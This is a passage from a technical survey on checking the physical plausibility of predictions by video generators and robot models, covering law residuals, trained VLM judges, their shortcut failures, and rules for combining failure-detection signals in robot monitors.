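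A port-Hamiltonian model describes a system by its energy:

rate of change of the state = (J − R) × (gradient of the energy) + G × (outside input)

J describes how energy moves between forms, for example from stretching to motion. R describes losses such as friction, and G describes how outside forces add or remove energy. Without outside input, the energy of such a model cannot rise. Tan and colleagues specify the general form of J, R and G and learn the energy function from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that works with few observations and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

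The researchers tested the system on a real metal spring, fixed at both ends and swinging from side to side. The original network had learned from simulations of a rigid body, and most of its errors on the spring were far above the threshold. The researchers then fitted the port-Hamiltonian model to the first 80% of 234 filmed frames and used it to predict the rest. The model had a lower error throughout than either a retrained network or a Gaussian process without the physical structure. The test covered only one object in one kind of motion, and the method requires someone to know what kind of friction is involved.

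The same idea would work for the superball after its first bounce. A rebound of 9.0 diameters from a drop of 10 implies a coefficient of restitution of √0.90, or about 0.95. A simple physics model with that value would predict the second rebound correctly.

### Measuring motion in generated videos

Early tests of physics in generated videos did not measure physical quantities directly. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A generator receives the start of each video and continues it for five seconds. The score reflects how closely the continuation matches the real footage in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, and a score of 100 means the generated video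 matches the real footage as closely as the second take does.

The best of the eight generators, all now old, scored 29.5. Motamed and colleagues describe their measures as proxies that do not directly quantify any physical phenomenon. For example, a generator can lose points for moving the camera even if its physics is right. Calculating the score also requires footage of the outcome.

In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six video generators pictures of a ball at a known height h and measured the time t it took to land in the generated videos. They calculated the effective gravity as 2h/t², which should be 9.81 m/s². The generators' averages ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², not far from the Moon's 1.6.

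These figures might mean only that the generators produce slow-motion video. To test this, the researchers estimated one speed correction for each generator from 30 videos and applied it to 45 others. They also had the generators drop two identical balls from different heights in the same scene. Since h = ½gt² for both balls, dividing one equation by the other gives

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

Gravity cancels, and so do the unknown scale and playback speed. The last column of the table shows how much longer the upper ball took than the lower one to fall the same distance, at 24 frames per second. The correct value is zero.

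| Generator | Average gravity (m/s²) | Average after speed correction | Range after speed correction | Upper ball's average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 9.39 | 1.26 to 29.11 | 6.7 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 13.78 | 1.75 to 321.30 | 2.2 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 10.34 | 1.40 to 69.96 | −2.8 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 10.24 | 1.76 to 49.15 | −4.2 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 10.86 | 1.81 to 76.04 | 4.0 |

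Slow motion can't be the whole explanation. A single correction for it brings the average acceleration close to Earth's gravity in most cases, but enormous differences between videos remain. Two balls in the same video can also fall at different rates.

Gao and colleagues extended this approach to 40 tasks, including pendulums, mirrors, melting ice and magnets. Most of their residuals are ratios like the one for the two balls. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers, whatever its speed. A VLM first checks that the required objects and events are visible. This check makes up 15% of the score, and the physical measurements make up the rest. The eight generators' average scores ranged from 18.8 to 57.8 out of 100, with Seedance 2.5 the highest.

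Performance varied widely between tasks. Seedance 2.5 scored 90.8 on the successive heights of a bouncing ball but only 29.5 on free fall. But the scores are hard to compare across tasks, because each residual e becomes a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), and the researchers chose the error scale a separately for each measure. On free fall, a residual of 0.1 halves the score. All eight generators scored above 93 on a task where liquid should settle at equal levels in two connected tubes, but there a difference in level of a tenth of the picture's height lowers that measure's score by only about 9%.

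To check their measurements, Gao and colleagues made 480 simple animations that obey the relevant laws. These scored 97.5 on average, which suggests that the method rarely penalises correct physics when the objects are easy to track. The test does not show how many violations the method catches.

For pairs of videos of the same task, the researchers' scores gave the same ranking or tie as a human rater in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for a VLM that scored the videos directly. Two human raters agreed with each other in only 57% of cases.

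In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that generators do poorly on mechanics and conservation laws. They tested six generators, each with and without a starting picture, and scores in this category ranged from 18.7 to 30.0 out of 100. Mak and colleagues report that the generators they tested handled inertia better than centre of mass, and tended to place objects where they looked plausible instead of where they would balance.

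Some useful laws involve neither energy nor momentum. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni et al., 2026) tests generated robot videos for five kinds of violation: objects that move before anything touches them, objects that appear or vanish, objects that pass through solid surfaces, robot parts that bend, and rigid objects that change shape. To detect bending, it tracks points on a robot part in three dimensions and finds the rotation and shift that best explain their movement. It then divides the remaining displacement by the part's length, so the result does not depend on the scale of the video.

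These checks had an average AUROC of 0.89 against human labels on 761 generated videos and 130 real ones, compared with 0.83 for the best VLM, Gemini 4 Argon, judging from still frames. The largest gain was on objects passing through surfaces (0.89 against 0.78), which may last only a few frames. Four of the five checks also use a VLM for part of the work, so the results don't compare measurement alone with a VLM. The labels also mark physical violations rather than wrong predictions.

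### Tracking errors, unknown scale and hidden forces

A law residual is only as reliable as the measurements used to compute it. In PVBench, Chen and colleagues varied how confident a program had to be before it counted something as an object. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced the correlation between measured scores and human ratings from 0.60 to 0.13, but the share of videos the program could score only fell from 84% to 80%. A poor setting can therefore make a check unreliable without causing many obvious failures.

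Tracking the wrong object is especially dangerous because the program still returns a normal-looking number. Thozhiyoor and colleagues checked every gravity value above 50 m/s² by hand and removed those caused by tracking errors. This catches errors that make a ball seem to fall far too fast, but not those that produce a believable value. Yang and colleagues use a second AI system to inspect the tracked outlines and either correct them or withhold a verdict. In their tests, this raised the average AUROC only from 0.892 to 0.894.

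Unknown scale is harder to deal with. An ordinary video does not show how many metres a pixel covers, and a generated video may not run at real speed. Ratios avoid the problem but hide some errors. Two balls that fall at the same rate under the Moon's gravity pass the two-ball test, but a robot that relied on this video to catch a ball on Earth would reach for it too late. Detecting this error requires a known length in the scene and a known frame rate.

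Hidden forces can make a correct prediction look impossible. *Physion-Eval* (2026) notes that viewers must infer force and energy from what is visible. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks shows two similar objects sliding down a copper ramp, one of which is a magnet. The magnet should arrive later, because its movement creates electric currents in the copper that slow it down. A detector that considers only gravity and friction would wrongly flag this delay. Wind, a hidden motor or a slight slope can cause similar false alarms.

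A detector therefore needs a third verdict, "cannot tell", for scenes in which it can't measure the motion or establish which forces act. Benchmarks don't always separate this verdict from failure. Gao and colleagues' program usually assigns a score of zero when it can't resolve a required measurement, although they state that such a zero doesn't establish a violation. Treating every unmeasurable scene as a failure would cause many false alarms in a robot, while treating it as a success would hide failures in the scenes that are hardest to see.

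## Trained judges of physical plausibility

People can see without an equation that milk has poured upwards or that a torn sheet has mended itself, but a law check can fail on such scenes. Developers use trained judges to spot these errors in scenes with cloth, liquids, breakage or cluttered rooms, where there is often no single object to track and no simple equation for the motion. *Physion-Eval* points out that methods based on the paths of a few prominent objects do not extend to fluids or combustion.

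A trained judge's score for a predicted video can be computed before the event happens, as can a law residual, which measures how far the video departs from a physical equation. But the judge may be unreliable in an unfamiliar scene, even though the equation stays the same.

### How to build a judge

The simplest way is to show a general VLM the video and ask whether it is physically plausible. This requires no new training data.

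A developer can also fine-tune a VLM on human ratings so that it predicts how people would rate a video. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) describes a variant that leaves the VLM unchanged. The VLM scores each video on several dimensions, a statistical model converts these scores into a predicted human rating, and a language model uses the prediction errors to revise the dimensions.

Either kind of judge can answer many specific questions instead of one general one. For a video of someone slicing a tomato, *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the knife touches the tomato, whether the tomato separates after the cut, and whether the two pieces still look like parts of the same tomato.

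### Judges that flag everything or nothing

In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested automatic judges on 1,000 video-game clips. Half showed a bug in the game's physics, such as a police car hovering above a street, and half showed normal motion. The judges are now old, but the results show that a common score can be misleading.

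That score is F1. It combines precision p, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall r, the share of violations caught:

F1 = 2pr/(p + r)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the bug-free clips that a judge correctly passes. If half the clips are buggy, a judge that flags every clip has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives it an F1 of 0.67 but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Judge | Buggy clips flagged | Sound clips flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
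|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore, one set-up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| VideoScore, another set-up | 99.6% | 98.8% | 66.8% | 50.4% |
| MIST | 96.8% | 83.4% | 69.1% | 56.7% |
| Gemini, simple prompt | 22.0% | 8.4% | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemini, five-level rating (DEVIL) | 62.2% | 23.8% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

MIST, a general detector of unusual events in video, had the highest F1, although it also flagged most of the physically plausible clips. DEVIL was the most accurate. It uses Gemini to rate how natural a video looks on a five-level scale, which worked much better than a simple prompt.

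VideoScore's numerical scores tended to rank buggy clips as more plausible than sound ones, with an AUROC of about 0.2. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUROC to about 0.8, higher than DEVIL's 0.72. The signal probably came from other differences between the clips, not from an understanding of physics. The buggy and sound clips were not matched, so they may have differed in ways such as camera movement or visual style.

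### Glitches that people notice

*Physion-Eval* compared ten VLMs with 16 untrained viewers. Each viewer watched a mix of real clips and generated clips with a clear physical glitch, and judged whether each clip looked physically realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the glitchy third-person videos and 90.1% of the first-person ones.

The paper's overall measure is the share of real clips judged realistic minus the share of glitchy clips judged realistic. Adding 1 to this difference and halving the result gives the balanced accuracy:

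| | Third-person videos | First-person videos |
|---|---|---|
| Best VLM | 60% | 55% |
| Viewers, depending on the generator | 62% to 69% | 74% to 81% |

The gap is small for third-person videos and large for first-person ones, which are closer to what a robot sees. Giving the VLMs more frames or more time to reason made little difference.

The AI company Reka objects that real and generated clips differ in more than their physics, so this test conflates detecting generated video with detecting glitches. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* therefore uses 250 matched pairs of simulated videos. The two videos in a pair are the same except that one contains a single violation, such as an object that vanishes or passes through another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 39.5%, counting a detection only if the model also named the right object and frames.

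Reka also looked for the causes of the errors. It printed a random number on every frame of a video. A VLM reported 80% to 100% of the numbers when it received the video, but all of them when it received the frames as separate images. It also reported every number in a video when the numbers were consecutive, which suggests that it filled in numbers it had not read. A judge that does not examine every frame can miss a violation that lasts only one or two frames. VLMs also often described an object that vanished near the edge of the picture as having left the scene, even if it had not been moving outwards.

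### Judges trained on human ratings

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 generators. The physics labels record whether a video breaks any of five rules:

- objects do not start moving without a force;
- solid objects do not change shape or size irregularly;
- liquids flow naturally;
- objects do not pass through each other;
- objects do not float or otherwise defy gravity.

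When two people rated videos for the same prompt, they agreed on the better one 70% of the time. This limits how closely any judge can be expected to match an individual rater.

The researchers fine-tuned a small VLM with 2 billion parameters on these labels. They report that it predicted human labels more accurately than GPT-4o, then a leading model. Its accuracy on physics is less clear, because the results list two versions, with physics error rates of 24.0% and 29.7%, compared with 36.0% for GPT-4o. Reka takes the 24.0% version to be the model before fine-tuning, which would mean that fine-tuning made its physics judgments worse. More likely, both versions are fine-tuned and only the 29.7% version reasons before answering, since a model this small would be unlikely to beat GPT-4o by 12 percentage points without fine-tuning.

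Even an error rate of 24.0% may be poor. Averaged over the 14 generators, about 82% of the human physics labels were "no violation". If the error rate counts individual labels, a judge that always answered "no violation" would be wrong only about 18% of the time.

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *WorldPhy* by balancing compliant and violating examples in the test set. They collected more than 12,000 ratings of robot videos. Each rating covers one of seven dimensions, six of them physical, and comes with a written explanation. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter VLM on these ratings and gave extra weight to errors on violations, because the model tended to overlook subtle violations. The table shows its accuracy on 1,400 held-out ratings.

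| Judge | All seven dimensions | Contact between objects | Support and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge | 73.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The fine-tuned judge is the best overall, but its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is small. The judge is weakest on the support and motion dimension, which covers objects that hover, fall at the wrong speed or change direction without cause. A detector for bouncing balls would depend mainly on this dimension.

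Chu and colleagues also showed people pairs of videos and asked them to choose one from each pair. The fine-tuned judge predicted 39 of 50 choices for generators represented in its training data and 38 of 50 for other generators. The judge from WorldModelBench predicted 25 and 26, respectively. With 50 pairs, 38 correct predictions are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 87%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in accuracy on unseen generators.

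Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PhyGround*, had 459 people rate videos from 1 to 5 on 13 physical laws, and kept the ratings of the 352 who passed quality checks. Their fine-tuned judge's average score differed from the human average by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This difference, called bias, measures how well a judge scores a video generator overall, but not how well it picks out bad videos. If people rate three videos 1, 3 and 5, a judge that gives all three a 3 has no bias, yet it cannot tell the worst video from the best.

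### Does asking smaller questions help?

Meng and colleagues wrote eight yes/no questions for each of 1,115 scenes. When they replaced the eight with one general question about plausibility, the accuracy of all three VLM judges fell to chance. The test's design may partly explain this drop. About half of the correct answers to the original questions are "yes", so if the researchers scored the answer to the general question against them, it would be right about half the time regardless of what the video showed.

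*PhyGround* offers better evidence because it compares scores with human ratings of the same videos. Without small questions in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the videos much too low. Its average for fluid scenes was 1.86, while the human average was 3.57. Adding two or three questions per physical law raised its average to 3.29. The questions also brought its scores closer to the human average for solid objects (from 1.76 to 2.29, against 2.95) and for light and shadow (from 2.64 to 3.28, against 3.62).

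Gemini still made some serious errors. In one video, a teapot turns on a stand in front of a mirror. People rated the reflection 4.7 on average, but Gemini rated it 1 and wrote that it violated the laws of reflection.

*Ego2Act* (2026), which evaluates generated first-person videos of people handling objects, found that judges did worse when they answered each check independently instead of in a fixed order. Scores rose by 6.8 points, while a measure of agreement with people fell from 0.62 to 0.51. This is possibly because some questions depend on the answers to others. For example, asking whether a cup moves with the hand makes little sense if the hand never grasped it.

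*OmniPhys* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for still images. It pairs each yes/no question with a statement about what the image should show, and an image passes only if it satisfies every question and statement. In a check on 200 images, the VLM judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80% of the time. All three annotators agreed on only 66% of the images.

False alarms accumulate when failing any one question fails the whole video. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a physically plausible video on each of eight questions, and the errors are independent, it will fail about 34% of such videos (1 − 0.95⁸) on at least one question. A developer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the combined verdict as well as that of each question.

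### Physical rules or rendering shortcuts

A judge can do well on a test without having learned the physical rule it is supposed to check. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this. The experiment uses still images, so it covers shadows, reflections and support but not motion.

The researchers rendered 500 groups of 11 images. Each group has one physically correct image and ten matched versions with different violations, such as a missing shadow, a shadow pointing the wrong way, a floating object or a mirror that reflects the wrong thing. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on 300 groups and used 50 to choose the best version. The remaining 150 groups formed three tests:

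- The standard test uses new scenes made in the same way as the training images.
- The appearance test uses new shapes, materials and lighting, but creates the violations by the same methods.
- The method test keeps the familiar range of appearances but creates each violation by a new method. For example, one way to make a shadow point in the wrong direction is to change the position of the light. Another is to paste in a shadow rendered under a different light.

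The judge had to decide whether an image was correct and, if not, name the violation and draw a box around the affected area. F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category. The last column shows how much the judge's box overlaps the true one.

| Test | F1, correct or violated | F1, all 11 categories | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| New appearance | 86.7 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
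| New method | 77.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| People, standard test | 96.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 |

The category score fell by 11.6 points when the appearance changed and by 23.2 points when the method of producing the violations changed. A shadow that points the wrong way breaks the same rule however it was made, so a judge that had learned only the rule should have done about equally well on the method test. The judge must have relied partly on traces of the method, such as a faint edge around a pasted shadow.

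The category score overstates how badly the judge would do as a detector, because a detector only has to detect that something is wrong. Some categories are also very similar. In an earlier pilot, the judge labelled every impossible overlap between objects as some other violation, usually a floating object. But the score for detecting any violation also fell by 17 points on the method test. Even on the standard test, the judge flagged 14% of the correct images.

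The experiment tested only LLaVA-1.5, a small, old model, on changed appearances and methods. Two newer models of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, did slightly better on the standard test, with category scores of 67.8 and 66.0. A much larger model might lose less accuracy on the other two tests.

### Scenes that are new to the judge as well

The experiment shows that a judge also has a training distribution. If the judge and the model it checks were trained on similar footage, the same scenes may be out of distribution for both, and the judge may fail where a detector is needed most.

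The tests of fine-tuned judges do little to rule this out. Lin and colleagues tested their judge only on videos from Veo 3.1, a generator left out of its training, but the judge had trained on seven other generators' videos of the same 250 prompts. WorldModelBench also tests its judge on the training prompts, using videos from other generators, and the unseen generators in *WorldPhy* appear to have started from the same set of 300 tasks as the training videos. These tests show that a judge can work on videos from a new generator, but not whether it can do so when the kind of scene is also new.

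Supporters of judges can reply that better training and tools reduce the problem. Matched pairs remove many misleading differences between sound and faulty examples, but not all, since Esfahani and colleagues used matched pairs and their judge still learned shortcuts. None of these studies measured how much worse that judge would have done without them.

A judge's verdict is easier to check if the judge must also locate the violation, because a person or program can inspect the object and frames it identifies. In the experiment with rendered images, however, the boxes became less accurate along with the verdicts. Requiring a location can therefore expose a lucky guess, but it does not make the judge robust.

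The evidence for tools is more encouraging. Reka found that giving a VLM the position of each object in every frame substantially improved its detection of vanishing objects and unexplained motion, but did not publish a figure. Yang and colleagues' tracking-based checks, most of which also use a VLM, had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best VLM judging from still frames. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) consider VLM judges unreliable on their own, so their evaluator for generated robot videos combines VLM answers with measurements of object and camera motion. These tools depend on accurate tracking, which is hardest in scenes with clutter or fluids, where judges are most useful.

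### Plausible bounces

In case A, the model predicts that the superball will rebound to 2.5 diameters. This looks like an ordinary bounce, so even a perfect judge of plausibility would miss the failure. A judge trained mainly on ordinary balls might also flag a correct prediction of 9 diameters as implausible.

Milkey and colleagues found the same kind of failure in generated robot videos. They gave video generators a picture and described a property that the picture does not show, such as that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. Human raters judged 47 of the 119 videos physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. One of the 34 received the highest plausibility rating even though its tea poured like water. One generator, whose robot often barely moved, produced 21 of the 34.

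Like a law check, a judge could detect the error if it were given the ball's coefficient of restitution. With a value of 0.95, it could check whether the ball rises to at least 8 diameters.

In case B, the predicted bounce is correct, so the judge should pass it. The strange colours and lighting could still lead the judge to reject it, because unfamiliar appearances reduced the accuracy of the judge that Esfahani and colleagues trained. A developer can test for this by rendering the same correct bounce in ordinary and strange light and comparing the verdicts. If they differ, the judge needs training examples of correct bounces in unusual light.

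## Comparing and combining the signals

Trained judges, law checks and the other signals make different mistakes, so a developer has to decide which ones to use and whether to combine them. In the last two columns of the table, case A is the superball, whose rebound the model predicts wrongly, and case B is the ordinary ball in strange light, whose rebound it predicts correctly.

| Signal | What it needs | Computing cost | Warns before the outcome? | Typical miss | Typical false alarm | Case A | Case B |
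|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference data | reference examples and an embedding network, ideally the model's own | low | yes | wrong prediction about a familiar-looking scene | right prediction in unfamiliar surroundings | missed | false alarm |
| Prediction error | the prediction and footage of the outcome | low | no, unless a second model scores a generated video | small physical error averaged over a large embedding | irrelevant detail that is hard to predict | caught after the bounce | passed if measured in height |
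| The model's own uncertainty | repeated outputs, or weights for a probe | high for repeated outputs, low for a probe | yes | error that every sample repeats | samples that differ only in appearance | missed | passed if measured in height |
| Agreement between text and video | a text answer and a generated video | high | yes | error that both share | wrong text or a faulty conversion | missed unless restitution is known | passed |
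| Law residual | known equations and motion that a program can track | low after tracking | yes | wrong prediction that breaks no law | hidden force or tracking error | missed unless restitution is known | passed |
| Trained judge | the video, plus human ratings if fine-tuned | medium | yes | wrong event that looks plausible | right event that looks odd | missed unless restitution is known | possible false alarm |

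Before the bounce, every signal misses case A for the same reason, so combining them can't help. Learning the ball's restitution would help more than adding any number of signals.

The methods also differ greatly in speed, which the table does not show. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, timed several robot failure detectors on one graphics processor. The robot's control model took 67 milliseconds to choose its next actions. Random network distillation added about 16 milliseconds, and methods that sample many possible plans added about 160. A method that repeatedly adds noise to the planned actions and tests how well the model removes it added about 700. A ball dropped from one metre lands after about 450 milliseconds, so the slowest method would give its warning too late, even though it does not need to observe the outcome. Repeated reconstruction can also be slow. *Unpacking Failure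 Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) notes that reconstructing a robot's planned actions R times takes about R times as much computation as generating them once.

### Three ways to combine signals

The simplest rule raises an alarm if any signal exceeds its threshold. It catches every failure that at least one signal catches, but it also raises every signal's false alarms. A stricter rule raises an alarm only if all the signals exceed their thresholds. This removes many false alarms but misses every failure that at least one signal misses.

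Liu and colleagues' detector shows both effects. One part scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other predicts what the image's embedding will be after the robot's proposed actions and scores that prediction. The table shows the results for 150 simulated runs, half of which failed. The rows marked "if independent" show the results expected if the two parts raised alarms independently of each other within the failed runs and within the successful runs.

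| Rule | Failures caught (of 75) | False alarms (of 75) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 45 (60%) | 14 (19%) | 71% |
| Predicted image only | 58 (77%) | 13 (17%) | 80% |
| Either | 62 (83%) | 21 (28%) | 77% |
| Either, if independent | 68 (91%) | 25 (33%) | 79% |
| Both | 41 (55%) | 6 (8%) | 73% |
| Both, if independent | 35 (46%) | 2 (3%) | 72% |

If two independent signals catch shares p and q of the failures, both catch pq of them and at least one catches p + q − pq. Here that gives 0.60 × 0.77 = 0.46 and 0.60 + 0.77 − 0.46 = 0.91. The same formulas apply to false alarms. But the two signals tended to raise alarms on the same runs, so accepting an alarm from either signal caught fewer failures than independence would predict, and requiring both removed fewer false alarms.

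Neither rule had a higher balanced accuracy than the predicted image alone in these figures, which come from one training run and one threshold setting. Averaged over three training runs and five threshold settings, "either" scored slightly higher, at 77.0% compared with 76.4% for the predicted image. The gain in speed was clearer. The average first alarm on a failed run came 33% of the way through instead of 41%, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run.

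A third option is to learn from labelled examples how much each signal should count. Logistic regression, for instance, turns two signals s₁ and s₂ into a probability of failure:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))

Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. A very high value of one signal can then outweigh a low value of the other, which neither simple rule allows in the same graded way. However, training requires examples of failures, and the weights may not suit new kinds of scene.

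*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a logistic combination of Mahalanobis distance and one other detector on software agents. In about a third of 1,002 episodes with deliberately introduced faults, only one of the two detectors caught the fault. Averaged over eight datasets, the combination had an AUROC of 0.83, versus 0.80 and 0.81 for the detectors alone. But on seven of the eight, it was no better than the better detector for that dataset, and its detection rate was 14 percentage points lower on average. Learned weighting therefore makes most sense when the developer doesn't know in advance which signal will suit the scenes.

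### False alarms from many signals

False alarms build up quickly under the "any" rule, as they do when a judge rejects a video for failing any one of several questions.

*Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with VLMs that looked for objects in simulated rooms. Each camera had its own copy of the same VLM, and the system reported an object if any copy did. When the object was absent, the system was right 79.9% of the time with four cameras but 46.6% with 32. A majority vote reduces such errors, but it overrules a single camera that has the only clear view of an object.

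Their solution was to combine the VLMs' probabilities pᵢ instead of their yes/no answers:

s = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

They fitted a separate threshold for s for each number of cameras. With 32 cameras, thresholding s had a balanced accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 80.4% for a majority vote and 73.3% for the "any" rule.

The same formula could combine failure signals if each were first converted to a probability. Suppose four signals give probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, s is about 2.9. If one signal gives 0.999 and the other three give 0.1, s is about 7.2. A threshold of 5 would raise an alarm only in the second case, while a majority vote would raise one only in the first. Which method is preferable depends on how far the developer trusts a very high probability from a single signal, since a tracking error, for instance, can produce an enormous law residual.

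### Why different blind spots matter

Under the "any" rule, a second signal is useful only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose the first signal catches 80 of 100 failures. If a second signal also catches 80, but 78 of those were already caught, the total rises only to 82. A weaker signal that catches 25 failures, 12 of them new, would raise the total to 92.

The two scores in Liu and colleagues' detector illustrate this. With the robot control model OpenVLA, the current-image score caught 60% of all failures but only 4 of the 17 that the other score missed. With a second control model, it added more, catching 9 of the 18 failures that the other score missed.

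The ideal pair of signals also depends on their false alarms and on the rule used to combine them. Under the "any" rule, the two signals should miss different failures but raise false alarms on the same predictions, so that the second adds few new false alarms. Under the "all" rule, they should catch the same failures but raise false alarms on different predictions. In case B, distance from reference data raises a false alarm, but the spread in predicted rebound heights may not, in which case requiring both would prevent the alarm.

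Of the six signals, a law residual and distance from reference data should complement each other well. The residual can flag a predicted gain in energy even in a familiar kitchen, while distance can flag an unfamiliar object whose predicted motion breaks no law. Combining distance with a trained judge is less promising for avoiding false alarms, because strange lighting can trigger both. Repeated samples and text–video agreement can both miss an error if the model always predicts the familiar outcome. These expectations are inferred from how the signals work, so a developer should test them by counting how often two signals miss the same failures.

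### Detectors that combine signals on robots

The best-documented combined detectors monitor how robots behave, not whether a model correctly predicts how a cup will fall or a ball will bounce. They are therefore relevant to physical prediction only by analogy, and their designs are more likely to transfer to it than their error rates are.

**FIPER**, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses random network distillation to detect unfamiliar camera images and also checks for a wide spread in the robot's planned actions. To measure spread, it samples many plans, sorts the proposed actions at each future step into bins, and computes the entropy. Variance would be misleading when a robot has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because the plans differ greatly. Entropy stays relatively low in that case because the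 actions fall into only a few bins. FIPER adds up each score over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failed runs and passed 65% of successful ones. With the same type of threshold, an alarm for either sign would have caught every failure but passed only 5% of the successes. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 67% for unfamiliarity alone and 74% for action spread alone. Most of the gain over action spread came from one task, pushing a chair, where balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 96%. However, *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that a clock that uses no sensor data matches or beats FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, though it never significantly beats FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

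**Sentinel**, which Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either is triggered. The first detects erratic behaviour. The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. Each time the robot plans, Sentinel samples many plans and measures how much the distribution of actions for the overlapping steps has changed since the last time. It adds up these changes over the run. The second detector is a VLM that judges from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a robot that stops moving or puts an object in the wrong place without behaving erratically, which the first detector often misses.

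The table shows two of the tests. In each cell, the first figure is the share of failures caught and the second is the share of successes passed.

| Test | Consistency of plans | VLM | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot pushing a chair | 80% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 90% |
| Simulated robots closing a box, erratic failures | 99% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 100% / 87% |

The combination helped with the chair, although that test had only ten failed and ten successful runs. With the box, adding the VLM raised the share of failures caught by one percentage point but lowered the share of successful runs correctly passed by seven, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The VLM was more useful in simulated tests where robots mainly failed by not making progress. In those tests, Sentinel caught 93% of failures, compared with 44% for the consistency detector alone, but its false-alarm rate was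 7 percentage points higher. Agia acknowledges that accepting an alarm from either detector can increase false alarms.

The VLM, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response, and the faster detector covers the erratic movements that do need one.

FIPER requires both signals, but Sentinel, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and Liu and colleagues' detector accept either. Liu and colleagues compared the two rules in four combinations of control model and task, and "either" had the higher balanced accuracy in three. The detectors differ partly because of how sensitive their individual signals are. With FIPER's time-varying thresholds, at least one of its two signals flags nearly every successful run, so requiring both is the only workable rule. Stricter thresholds raised the share of successful runs that "either"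 left unflagged from 5% to 43%, but its balanced accuracy was still only 68%. A developer therefore has to choose the rule and the thresholds together.

**ODiSAR** comes closer to physical prediction because it forecasts how a ship or robot will move. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) calls the forecasting model a digital twin, a software copy of a machine that is kept up to date with the machine's sensor readings. For each forecast, ODiSAR measures how badly a small network reconstructs it and uses Monte Carlo dropout to measure how much repeated forecasts vary. Both signals are available before the forecast period begins.

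A high reconstruction error marks the forecast as out-of-distribution, whatever the variance. The variance shows how confident the model is, so there are four categories, with in-distribution and out-of-distribution forecasts each divided into confident and uncertain ones. Isaku and colleagues suggest responding immediately and automatically to confident out-of-distribution cases, and monitoring uncertain ones further or having a human review them.

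ODiSAR was tested on a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents, and on a simulated office robot with noise in its position readings. The baseline was forecast error, the difference between the forecast and what then happened.

| Test | ODiSAR, AUROC | Forecast error, AUROC | ODiSAR, F1 | Forecast error, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94% | 64% |
| Office robot | 96.5% | 96.6% | 89% | 84% |

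On the ferry, the detectors differed greatly in F1 but little in AUROC, which suggests that the forecast-error detector's main problem was a badly placed threshold. The labels mark periods of disturbance, not wrong forecasts, so the test doesn't show how well ODiSAR catches failures. The second signal, variance, was not equally useful in both cases. Nearly all the ferry's out-of-distribution forecasts were uncertain. The office robot's forecasts were all confident, whether in or out of distribution, so variance could not help decide which ones a person should review. Isaku and colleagues think the model may have been overconfident because its training data lacked variety.

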